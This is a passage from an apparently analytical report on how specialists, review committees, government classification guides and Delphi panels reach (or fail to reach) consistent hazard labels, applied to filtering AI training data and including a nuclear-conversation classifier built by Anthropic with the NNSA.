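| 2 in 8 | 24% | 36% | 10% |
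| 1 in 8 | 51% | 50% | 2% |

If each committee followed the majority of its members' initial opinions, nearly all of them would let both projects continue. They would differ much more often in whether any member argued for stopping. The effect of who happens to be on a committee therefore depends on how much a lone objector can influence the decision through discussion.

These estimates are uncertain because they come from only eight people. A 95% confidence interval for the true share behind "two in eight" runs from about 3% to 65%, and at those extremes the 24% becomes 85% or 0.5%. Institutions also choose committee members mostly from their own staff, rather than at random from all experts. Those staff may have similar training and ideas about normal risk, so one-sided committees are probably more common than the formula implies. Larger committees would help, but to have a 95% chance of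 including someone who would stop the project, a committee would need 11 members in the first case and 23 in the second.

### When discussion helps and when it hardens opinion

Discussion can correct a one-sided committee if one member knows a fact that the others don't. A member who has tried a technique might point out that it almost never works, or a member with a security background might know that nobody has shown interest in it. Greene and colleagues expect groups to vary less than individuals for this reason.

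Discussion can also make decisions worse. Suppose all five members of a committee arrive mildly in favour of a project. Each hears four colleagues give reasons for approving it and none against, so they all leave more confident without learning anything new about the risk. Psychologists call this group polarisation. Greene and colleagues argue that it makes a committee without an initial dissenter unlikely to change its mind. They note anecdotal reports that committees approve nearly every project, which fits this account but would also be expected if nearly every project were harmless.

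One recommendation is for committee members to think privately and then each state their opinion in full before any discussion. This should bring out objections that junior members would otherwise keep to themselves, though not objections that nobody on the committee has thought of.

### Why do committees and journals flag so little?

Rappert (2014) collected figures from journals and funders in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the American Society for Microbiology's journals after 2003, editors referred three for extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down on scientific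 grounds.

The rates may be low because little research is dangerous enough to flag. They were low at organisations with different procedures, and DURC was rare even at Fauci's infectious-disease institute. Greene and colleagues also think that most synthetic biology projects have little or no DURC potential.

The other explanation is that reviewers don't recognise dangerous work. Many journals weren't set up to look for it. David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals for a 2011 article, and only 7.7% of the 155 that responded had a written dual-use policy. Journals with nothing to report may have been less likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. Rappert adds that many scientific bodies had concluded that researchers knew too little about how others might misuse their work. US spending on biodefence research also rose by billions of dollars after 2001, which should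 have produced more work of concern, but reviewers flagged few cases. The alarm over the H5N1 studies came only after the manuscripts had been written.

Reviewers can also notice a problem and let it pass. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know reports a single case in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. According to the group, government emails from 2016 show NIH scientists debating whether coronavirus experiments in Wuhan needed stricter scrutiny, then relying on assumptions instead of checking.

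The flagging rates don't show which of the two explanations is right, because nobody knows how many submissions were dangerous. If one in 1,000 of the Nature group's submissions deserved a flag, there were 74 such papers, and editors caught at most 28 of them. If only one in 10,000 did, there were about seven, and most of the flags were false alarms. Still, the missing policies and the late alarm over H5N1 make it unlikely that reviewers caught nearly everything.

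A second review of a random sample of unflagged work would answer much of this question. The July policy permits such a review, since the national body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists declare their work free of concern.

### The 2025 review of NIH grants

In 2025, NIH flagged far more work than before, largely because its leaders used a broader criterion. After the May executive order, NIH announced that it would suspend projects that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and would accept no requests for exceptions. The director's office asked the infectious-disease institute to identify projects that could potentially meet the definition. Staff there drew up a list, then cut it to the projects they judged did meet the definition. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.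 In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate.

Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, drew on press reports and its own count to report that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. NIH's reviewers had considered nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe. Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

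The staff and Memoli worked from the same grants and the same definition, but the staff were deciding whether each project was dangerous gain-of-function research, while Memoli wanted every project that might be. Twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards fell under the outcome about resistance to treatment. Many of the suspended studies look for genes that help the bacterium survive antibiotics, so a cautious reader could put them on a list of possible cases. Treatment Action Group replies that the studies examine resistance that already exists in nature. The group has an obvious interest in the funding, but its reply is a good reason to clear such studies on closer review.

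A broad list is sensible if the closer review comes soon, but this pause has lasted more than a year. A developer would make a similar mistake if it told specialists to flag anything that might be hazardous, planning to check the flags later, and then trained the filter without doing so.

### What committees can do that labellers can't

A committee can ask the scientists what they meant, request more data, or approve the project on condition that they change it. These options make a committee's decisions look more consistent than its members' opinions are. A member who thinks an experiment is dangerous and one who thinks it is harmless can both vote to approve it with a weakened strain. Two labellers who disagreed in the same way would give a document describing that experiment opposite labels, because they cannot change the experiment.

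A committee can also change its decision while the research is under way. Under the July policy, scientists who discover that their project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and tell their funder within 24 hours. A developer can correct a hazard label just as quickly, but the correction won't remove what a model has already learned from the document.

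## Do government classification guides produce consistent labels?

Review committees judge each project afresh, but in the US government one official decides that a piece of information is secret and records the decision in a classification guide. Many other people then apply the guide to whatever they write. A developer that gives a rubric to a team of labellers is doing much the same thing. The government has used this method for decades, and its auditors have published some of the results.

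### From one decision to many labels

The main rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and which was still in force in August 2026. Only designated officials can make the first decision about an item, known as original classification. The text published by the White House sets four conditions:

- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns, produces or controls the information.
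- The information falls into one of the order's listed categories.
- The official has reasonable grounds to expect that a leak would damage national security, and can describe the damage.

The official then chooses a level based on the damage a leak would cause. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Executive Order 13526* (2010), this is "damage" for Confidential, the lowest level, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Adjectives distinguish these levels, as they do on the overall harm scale, where the *SciHazard* experts agreed least. With a good guide, only the official has to interpret them.

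The order's implementing rules require a guide to name the official responsible, give each item a classification level and set a date or event that ends its classification. Guides should also state the reason for each decision. In derivative classification, staff who summarise, copy or reuse the information carry its marking into the new document. They mark each paragraph as well as the whole document.

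Agencies had more than two thousand classification guides when Obama signed the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, wrote in its *ISOO Director’s Message* (2006) that more than three million people could, at least in theory, classify derivatively.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers nuclear weapons information separately. Weapon designs and methods of producing the nuclear material are Restricted Data, which is secret by law from the moment anyone creates it, so no official has to make an original decision to classify it. The executive order leaves the protection and release of Restricted Data to the Act.

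### A mock guide entry

Suppose a government keeps an emergency reserve of blankets in warehouses around the country. Its guide might contain this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | The number of blankets in any one warehouse |
| Level | Confidential |
| Reason | A hostile state could learn which region is least ready for a winter emergency |
| Duration | Until the warehouse closes, or ten years at most |
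| Owner | Director of the reserve |
| Last review | January 2026 |

A clerk writes, "The Northfield warehouse has 42,000 blankets." That sentence is Confidential. The clerk doesn't need to estimate the damage from disclosing it, because the director has already done so.

Another clerk writes, "All six bays at Northfield are full, and each takes about 7,000 blankets." Anyone can work out the total of about 42,000 blankets, though the sentence doesn't state it. One careful reader would mark the sentence Confidential for that reason, while another would leave it unmarked because the entry covers the number of blankets and not the size of the bays.

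The stated reason supports marking the sentence, because an estimate would help a hostile state almost as much as an exact count. The director could resolve this by adding "or any figures that allow a close estimate" to the entry, but people would then disagree about what counts as close.

Under the order, officials making an original classification decision should not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to. O'Brien and colleagues took the opposite approach, instructing Llama to treat borderline documents as hazardous.

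### What auditors find

Published error rates are high, but most of the errors concern how staff fill in the markings. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers inspections of five agencies, which found errors or discrepancies in 34% of 161 classified documents. The most common problem was a missing list of sources, which makes a marking hard to check but doesn't make it wrong.

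CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) combines 2013 and 2016 reviews by the internal watchdogs of 13 agencies. Some of these reviews counted wrong classification levels separately from other errors. GAO, Congress's auditor, did the same in a 2006 review of Defense Department offices.

| Audit | Documents | Errors of any kind | Wrong or doubtful classification |
|---|---|---|---|
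| GAO, Defense offices, 2006 | 111 | 83% had a marking error | 26% |
| Defense inspector general, 2013 | 220 | 70% | About 10% |
| Energy inspector general, 2016 | 232 | 153 marking errors | 7%, all over-classified |
| Treasury inspector general, 2016 | 108 | 90% | Not given separately |
| Information Security Oversight Office, 2024 | 161 | 34% | Not given separately |

The last column matters most for designing hazard labels, and its figures are much less alarming than those in the column before it. The Transportation Department's inspector general estimated that 7.5% of documents in one part of the department and 3.5% in another were over-classified. GAO's 26% is the outlier, but GAO did not choose its documents at random and warned against generalising from them. The CIA also singled out paragraph marking as a major shortcoming in its *FY 2015 Agency Annual Self-Inspection Program Data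 Report* (2015), which covers 2,614 documents.

In these audits, the auditors could already see the markings they were checking, so they may have accepted some that they would not have chosen themselves. A labelling project would instead measure agreement by having two members of staff separately apply the same guide to the same unmarked documents, but nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest evidence is a survey of 129 Defense Department staff, 60% of whom had come across similar information classified at different levels. The survey did not measure how often this happened.

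The audits also can't show whether good guides work, because so many guides were poor or unused. The oversight office examined nine guides in 2024 and found only one without a deficiency. Two did not give a level for every item, and three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. In 2013, 15 of 75 Homeland Security staff interviewed had never used or seen a guide, and Justice Department staff did not consult theirs when they classified derivatively.

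The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Information Security Oversight Office Performance Audit* (2024) found that the oversight office had no fully defined and documented method for monitoring classification. The oversight office also changed its scoring system during 2024, so comparing its 34% with earlier figures would not show whether agencies have improved.

### The same records, judged again

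The best evidence that people judge the same records differently comes from an unusual episode at the National Archives. Starting in 1999, several agencies re-reviewed files that were already public and had at least 25,315 records withdrawn. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) then reviewed a sample of 1,353 of those records.

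They concluded that 64% of the sampled records clearly met the standard for secrecy, 24% clearly did not and 12% were questionable. At least 12% of the sample had apparently been properly declassified before an agency wrongly made the records secret again. The share of withdrawals that were clearly justified ranged from 50% to 98% across the separate efforts to find records to withdraw.

J. William Leonard, who directed the office, wrote that even trained staff with the latest guides to hand "got it clearly right only 64% of the time". That figure is fair for this sample but a poor estimate of everyday accuracy, because the sample contained only records that somebody had picked out as suspect. Many of those were presumably hard cases.

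The CIA withdrew some records to hide which others it considered sensitive, not because it misjudged them. When it reviewed its first batch from one collection, it proposed to release 32% in full, classify parts of 68% and classify less than 1% completely. It then withheld the entire batch, plus a similar number of unclassified records. Leonard complained that even the audit team couldn't tell the sensitive records from the decoys.

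A developer that reused old release decisions as hazard labels would get unreliable labels, because a decision to withhold a record doesn't show whether the official thought it dangerous, misread the guide or wanted to hide something else.

### Why doubtful cases become secret

Justice Department officials told their inspector general that they would "err on the side of caution" and classify when in any doubt. They feared accidentally releasing a secret and worried little about classifying too much, and some pointed out that people who overclassified faced no consequences. The executive order directs officials not to classify when there is significant doubt, but that instruction does little to counter their fear of being blamed for a leak.

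The wider system does little to correct this. The law allows agencies to reward staff for accurate classification, but none of the 13 inspectors general found an agency that had done so, and none reported a penalty for an inappropriate decision. Software defaults can add to the problem. One Energy Department e-mail system marked every message at the highest level the system could carry, regardless of content.

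The Energy Department's 2016 audit fits this account, with 17 over-classified documents and none under-classified. But auditors usually draw their samples from documents that already carry a classification marking, so they can find a Top Secret paragraph marked Secret but not classified information in an unmarked document. The true balance of errors is therefore probably less one-sided than the audits suggest. Anthropic's team similarly read only flagged documents when it checked its experimental filter, so it couldn't see what the filter had missed.

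Habit also affects how people classify documents. According to Courthouse News Service, the Justice Department's inspector general found no sign of widespread misclassification but gave some striking examples. One FBI official had classified a terrorist watch list that was supposed to be public, explaining that this was the practice at a previous agency. Specialists who move between laboratories, companies and government could similarly bring old habits to a labelling project.

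Hazard labellers would feel a similar pull towards caution if a developer investigated every dangerous document they missed but never counted the useful ones they removed. A developer may have good reasons to over-filter, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. But it should make that choice openly when it sets the removal threshold, rather than leave it to labellers' fear of blame, which varies between labellers and which nobody can adjust for afterwards.

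### Machines trained on old decisions

The executive order declassifies permanently valuable records after 25 years unless a review finds grounds for an exemption. The State Department (2024) expected the growing number of diplomatic cables to make human review unsustainable, so it trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions. It began with cables because they have a uniform structure and people had already reviewed those from 1995 to 1997.

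The State Department's model marks cables to declassify or keep secret when its confidence is high, and people review the rest. Government Executive (2023) reported that on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, the model agreed with human reviewers about 96% of the time and cut manual work by up to 63%. FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* quotes another official's figure of 97% to 99% for the same pilot, though the two officials may have counted different things.

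State Department slides published by the National Academies contain more useful figures. When the department used the model on 1998 cables, people checked samples of its high-confidence decisions.

| Model's decision | Cables checked | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Keep secret, first check | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| Keep secret, second check | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% |

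The department traced the 58.1% to reviewers who had misunderstood the declassification guidance, and says it solved the problem by going over the policy with them again. The model was trained on earlier reviewers' decisions, so it presumably still reflected their reading of the guidance. A labelling project could use a model to notice when its specialists have drifted from their past standard, though a drop in agreement wouldn't show whether the model or the specialists were right.

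An overall agreement figure would have hidden the problem. If the model declassified 99 cables for every one it kept secret, the agreement rates in the table would give overall agreement of 99.8% in the first check and 99.5% in the second. Hazardous documents are also rare, so a developer should report agreement separately for the documents a filter keeps and those it removes.

High agreement also shows only that the model reproduces the labels it was trained on. As the American Historical Association notes, the algorithm doesn't understand the information it sorts. It may be relying largely on subject matter. Souza and colleagues applied machine learning to nearly a million cables from the 1970s. According to their abstract, quoted in *Automatically Identifying Government Secrets* by the security writer Bruce Schneier, cables about subjects such as military operations and international negotiations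 were more likely to be secret. A filter that learned only such patterns would remove whole subjects, including their harmless parts.

### A nuclear guide for a chatbot

The closest use of this method in AI is on conversations rather than training documents. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic announced a classifier in August 2025 that detects worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it with Energy Department laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile.

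NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, then drew up a list of indicators that distinguish possible weapons work from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company to see it. People who didn't know the secrets could therefore apply criteria chosen by people who did, much as staff do with a classification guide.

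The NNSA and Anthropic could not test the classifier on real examples, because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. According to CDO Magazine (2025), the test used 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

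The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a concerning prompt it missed. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of concerning ones, so about 73% of the prompts were concerning and only about 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms in 80 harmless prompts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter, because almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. If 100 of 100,000 such conversations were concerning, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate might correctly flag 95 of them but would also raise about 1,000 false alarms.

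Anthropic found false alarms after it began running the classifier on a share of real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reads several flagged conversations together, classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no accuracy figures. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published how often NNSA specialists agreed with one another about the indicators or the test labels.

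Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the project "security theater". The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises the criticism that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier is therefore moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

Khlaaf's argument is persuasive for design details that exist only in classified files, but less so for public material, because a model may help someone find and combine unclassified facts. The NNSA's year of testing suggests that its staff thought the risk worth examining, but they haven't published their findings. Khlaaf's argument also supports choosing training documents carefully, because if a model's knowledge limits the harm it can do, that choice matters more than monitoring users' questions.

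### What a document-labelling project could borrow

The most useful part of the system is writing rules for individual items. Two specialists are more likely to agree on whether a paper contains a specific listed item than on whether it is hazardous, and marking each paragraph shows which passage the label is based on. Giving a reason beside each item helps specialists label cases that the item's wording doesn't quite cover.

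Each item also needs an owner who can answer questions and a date for its next review. Without these, guides become outdated. More than half of the Defense Department guides that its inspector general examined in 2013 still cited an executive order that a newer one had replaced. Hazard items could become outdated faster, since a new AI model may make a difficult step easy within months.

Part of the government's appeals process is worth copying. A panel of senior officials rules on disputes over whether information should stay secret, and agencies must write its rulings into their guides, so one appeal can correct many later labels. But the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that the panel has a backlog of over 1,200 appeals, more than half of which reached it because an agency missed a deadline. The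 scientists whose papers a training-data filter removes don't know about it, so they can't appeal. Labellers, or a specialist appointed to argue for keeping documents, would have to appeal for them.

Other features depend on the government's control of its own information. An official can classify only what the government owns, produces or controls, whereas a web corpus consists of other people's published writing. The 2006 auditors found that withdrawing a record did little good if it had already appeared elsewhere, and could draw attention to it. A filter's guide has to base labels on how much a model would learn from a document, because filtering isn't meant to make the document secret.

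Classification guides also work best when the secret is a single fact, such as a number, a name or a date. The virus troubleshooting guide that the virologist and the threat analyst disagreed about contains no such fact. Any danger it poses comes from how much ordinary advice it gathers in one place and whether that advice works. An item in a classification guide could describe that kind of help in general terms, but specialists would still have to judge each document.

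Staff who classify derivatively usually know where their information came from and can copy the source's marking, whereas a labeller reading an anonymous web page has no marked source. A detailed list of hazardous items would also be useful to an attacker, so a developer, like the NNSA, would have to write a list that it can safely share with the people who apply it.

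## Can structured rounds of judgment bring specialists to agreement?

A classification guide is based on one official's decision, but a developer whose specialists disagree has no such official. If it holds a meeting, the most senior or most talkative specialist may decide for everyone. The Delphi method replaces the meeting with questionnaires. Specialists judge privately, read an anonymous summary of one another's judgments, and then judge again.

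Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described an early trial of the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. The panel included four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a 100-fold difference. After several more questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360, a little over twofold. The trial showed that the method could narrow a disagreement, but not that it made the answers more accurate, because nobody could check which number was right.

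For a hazard label, the procedure would go like this:

1. Each specialist reads the document alone, grades it and writes down a reason.
2. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone the median grade, the spread and the reasons.
3. Each specialist privately grades the document again. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, set out, anyone outside the middle half of the answers has to defend their answer or reconsider it.
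4. The facilitator applies a stopping rule fixed in advance, such as a limit of two rounds.

As with calibration meetings, the stopping rule needs a limit on rounds as well as a target for agreement. Nobody has to give in at the end, because the group's answer is a statistic, usually the median. *BioTIER*'s reviewers, by contrast, had to reach consensus on every prompt.

### One document, two rounds

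Suppose six specialists grade the troubleshooting guide for growing animal viruses that the virologist and the threat analyst disagreed about. On their scale, 1 means no help to an attacker, 2 means some help that the guide's ordinary uses outweigh, 3 is borderline, 4 means enough help to justify removing the guide, and 5 means help towards a catastrophe. The grades and reasons in this example are invented.

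| Specialist | Round 1 | Reason | Round 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Most of it is in textbooks | 2 | No change |
| B | 2 | The fixes only work for a weakened vaccine strain | 2 | No change |
| C | 3 | Unsure how much a novice would gain | 2 | B's point settles it |
| D | 4 | Replaces an experienced colleague | 2 | Checked B's point, which is right |
| E | 4 | Saves a novice weeks of failure | 2 | Saves weeks only with a harmless virus |
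| F | 5 | The natural virus could cause an epidemic | 3 | Some of the advice may carry over |

Only B knew the fact that mattered. The other panel members did not know who had supplied it, so they would have given it the same weight if B had been the most junior person on the panel.

Now suppose the fixes work just as well for the natural virus, and the specialists also estimate how many percentage points the guide would add to a lone novice's chance of growing it.

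| Specialist | Round 1 | Estimate | Round 2 | Estimate and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 points | 2 | 10 points, but vaccine researchers need such guides |
| B | 2 | 5 points | 2 | 10 points, too little to justify losing it |
| C | 3 | 10 points | 2 | 10 points, a risk worth taking |
| D | 4 | 15 points | 4 | 10 points, too much for a virus that spreads |
| E | 4 | 20 points | 4 | 10 points, and a model can do without one guide |
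| F | 5 | 30 points | 4 | 10 points, which no ordinary use justifies |

The specialists now agree about the guide's effect but have split into two groups over whether that effect is acceptable. The median grade is 3, "borderline", which none of them chose. More rounds would probably only add pressure to agree. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) mentions some evidence that feedback produces very little convergence when people express personal values.

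The scale caused part of the disagreement because it combines the size of the danger and its acceptability in a single judgment, as the biosecurity board's votes on the bird flu papers did. If the six had graded only how much the guide helps, they would have agreed.

### What counts as consensus?

Delphi studies have no agreed definition of consensus, according to *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*. The paper cites a review in which most of the studies had no formal criterion for consensus, though the majority still determined whether their panels had reached it.

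Even under formal criteria, the same grades can count as consensus by one rule and not by another. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (Sabra, Frieß and colleagues, 2026) required 75% of experts to choose the same point on a scale for full consensus, and 75% to fall within three adjacent points for a "weak tendential consensus". The second set of grades above, three 2s and three 4s, would meet the weaker standard. It would fail the rule in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which required at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it.

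The weaker test is too easy to pass on a five-point scale. If 12 experts chose their grades at random, at least nine would land on the middle three points about 23% of the time. A developer should count a panel as agreed only if nearly all the grades fall on the same side of the removal threshold.

### What biosecurity panels have agreed on

Boddie and three co-authors used a Delphi survey for their 2015 *Science* article on the bioweapons threat. The two 2026 studies apply the method to AI, although weapons and cyberattacks together were only one of the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues covered.

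| Study | Panel | Rounds | Consensus rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boddie | 59 US experts in biology and security | 2 | Statistical summary of answers | Large disagreement about the threat |
| Sabra and colleagues | 13 experts from German-speaking countries, 12 of whom took the surveys | Interviews, 2 surveys and 2 workshops | 80% on yes-or-no questions, 75% on scales | Consensus that regulation will not keep pace, dissent on several specific measures |
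| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts, 214 of whom finished | 3 | 90% within one point of the median and over 60% on it, for ratings of vulnerability and responsibility | Consensus mostly on extreme ratings |

Experts agreed most easily on general statements. In *Assessing the Biological Threat*, slides for a 2015 meeting in Geneva, Boddie (2015) reported that 51 of the 59 experts (86%) believed there was a "red line" for research that characterises biological threats, but few of them defined it, so the result gives labellers little guidance. Two years later, Watson, Watson and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* that the line still needed discussion.

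Sabra and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Their panel agreed that raising awareness was the most effective way for governments to improve biosecurity, but not on how to raise it. Most of the experts barely changed their ratings between surveys. The questionnaire may be partly responsible. The first survey had 131 items and was meant to take 15 to 20 minutes, which leaves seven to nine seconds per item, hardly enough time to reconsider an opinion.

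Saeri and colleagues' results are more worrying for a filter. Their experts rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, and reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The consensus rule is unlikely to have caused this gap, since "within one point of the median" covers three grades in the middle of the scale and only two at the end. If experts grade the hazard of documents in a similar way, three rounds of Delphi would mostly confirm the labels of obvious documents and leave the borderline ones in dispute.

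The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely the risks were to end in catastrophe. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21% within five years if nobody took new precautions. Saeri and colleagues treat most disagreement about who is vulnerable as factual and most disagreement about who is responsible as a matter of values. They conclude that Delphi exposes these disagreements rather than resolving them. That may be useful enough for a developer, which needs to know whether a dispute is about facts or values.

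### Do panels become more accurate or just more alike?

The main objection to Delphi is that people may move towards the median only because it is the median. The best evidence on this comes from experiments that Dalkey and others ran at RAND in 1968. They asked students questions with checkable answers, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965.

In one experiment, two groups of five answered some questions through anonymous rounds and others through discussion. The anonymous median was more accurate on 13 questions, and the discussion group's answer was more accurate on seven. That difference is not statistically significant, but other experiments also favoured anonymous rounds. In one of them, 23 students answered 20 questions, saw the group's answers and tried again. The median improved on eight questions and got worse on four. When the students then discussed the questions in small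 groups, the median improved on nine and got worse on eight.

Two findings suggest that conformity alone does not explain why people changed their answers. Students who answered again without seeing the group's answers did not improve overall, so the feedback contributed to the other students' improvement. How far people moved also depended on their distance from the true answer, as well as from the median. Presumably those who knew something about a question kept their answers, while those who were guessing changed theirs.

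Other findings support the sceptics. The gains in accuracy were small, and the groups' errors were larger than random scatter around the truth would produce, which means that members shared a bias that feedback can't remove. For instance, if the virologists who overestimated the novices in the laboratory trial had formed a Delphi panel, each would have seen that high forecasts were normal, and any who had guessed close to the truth might have had to defend it. The superforecasters were much more accurate, so on a mixed panel the virologists would at least have seen a better forecast.

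Telling the students one another's reasons didn't help either, but those reasons were also guesswork, and Dalkey notes that no experiment fed back hard information. The result may not apply to the first example above, where a reason closed the gap, because the others could look up B's point about the vaccine strain. I expect reasons of that kind to improve a hazard label, though the RAND experiments don't test this.

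Harold Sackman, also writing for RAND, called the conventional Delphi method "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) and wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it, except perhaps in informal exercises. That seems too harsh on anonymous feedback, which did at least as well as discussion in the student experiments, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who presents a narrow final range as evidence of accuracy. The spread in the first round is a better guide to uncertainty, because nobody has yet seen anyone else's answer. On average, the students' first-round errors grew in proportion to that spread.

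A labelling project could run its own test for conformity by showing half the panel only the reasons for the grades and the other half only the median grade. If the median alone shifts grades as much as the reasons do, the specialists are probably conforming.

### Three alternatives to Delphi

Three later methods still start with private judgments but differ in how they use discussion and combine the answers. All were designed to estimate quantities, so a labelling project would have to ask something like "Of 100 novices given this document, how many would complete the step?" instead of asking for a grade.

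The IDEA protocol is named for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Specialists first research the question and privately give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence that the range contains the true value. They then discuss why their answers differ, without trying to agree, and privately estimate again. The facilitator averages the second estimates. The discussion lets specialists question a claimed fact directly, which is slow by questionnaire.

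The Sheffield elicitation framework also begins with private estimates, but the group then agrees on a single set of probabilities. The facilitator asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Specialists therefore don't have to abandon their own views, but the method depends heavily on the facilitator and gives senior people another chance to dominate.

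Roger Cooke's method needs no agreement at all. It gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, experts typically give a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low one and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one. Over 20 questions, the truth should therefore fall outside an expert's range about twice. If it does so ten times, the expert is badly overconfident. An expert's weight, before the organisers scale the weights to add up to 1, is

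w = c × i, or 0 if c is below a cut-off

where c measures how well the expert's ranges match the true answers and i is higher for narrower ranges. An expert can't earn much weight by giving ranges so wide that they are always right.

This method is the only one of the three that tests how reliable a specialist's judgment is. A virologist who confidently made far too high a forecast for the novices would have been given less weight. Finding enough test questions is difficult, because biosecurity has few trials like the one with novices, and a question is useless once the experts have read the answer. Computer security has better material, because a project can run attack code and see what happens. Even there, the scores measure factual judgment and can't be used to decide whose risk tolerance is right.

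### What it costs, and where to spend it

The RAND students took about two and a half hours to answer five trivia questions. With five people in a group, that is about 2.5 person-hours per question.

Delphi takes too much specialist time for routine labelling. Each specialist might need roughly 20 minutes to read a document and write a reason, plus ten minutes for the second round. Six specialists would then spend three hours in total on each document, and the facilitator perhaps another hour. At that rate, 1,000 documents would take 3,000 specialist hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

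Writing a rubric takes much less time. If 12 specialists each spend seven minutes over two rounds on each of 50 proposed items and attend two three-hour workshops, the total is about 140 hours. Labellers can then apply each item to thousands of documents. The panel should judge specific items with sample passages attached, because agreement on general principles has given labellers little guidance.

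Delphi also makes sense for the hardest documents in a reference set. Two specialists could label 1,000 documents independently in about 670 hours. If they disagreed on 150, a panel of six could take those through two rounds in another 450 hours. The project should calculate its agreement figures from the independent labels and record any disagreement that remains after the second round.

The written reasons need the same protection as the labelled documents. Sabra and colleagues withheld the results of an attack scenario they had developed with their panel. The organisers of a forecasting tournament went further and did not collect written reasons for some questions about catastrophic pathogens, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. A labelling panel that did the same would lose the facts that might settle a dispute.

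## When specialists still disagree, whose label should stand?

Specialists still disagree about some documents even after structured rounds, and the developer must either train on each one or leave it out. Each of the usual rules for deciding rests on an assumption about who is likely to be right.

| Rule | What happens | Assumption about the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | One "hazardous" label removes the document | Specialists mostly err by overlooking dangers |
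| Majority | The more common label stands | Each specialist is usually right, and they err independently |
| Unanimity | The document stays unless everyone flags it | Specialists mostly err by raising false alarms |
| Senior adjudicator | One further expert decides | That person knows more, or is responsible for the definition |
| Discussion to consensus | Labellers talk until they agree | Someone noticed or knows a thing that would persuade the rest |
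| Deferral | Nobody decides yet | Better evidence will arrive later |

Deferring the decision still has an effect, because an undecided document is either in the training data or out of it. Leaving it out is easier to reverse, because the developer can add it to the next model's training data.

Teams often combine rules. For *SafeTutors*, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher chose the label when they couldn't agree. In a later stage, three annotators voted, and the senior researcher settled the 4.2% of items on which all three gave different labels.

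When specialists agree on the facts but accept different amounts of risk, as in the second Delphi example, there is no rule for choosing the correct label. The result of a vote there would have depended only on how many cautious people the developer had hired.

### Three experts and a million documents

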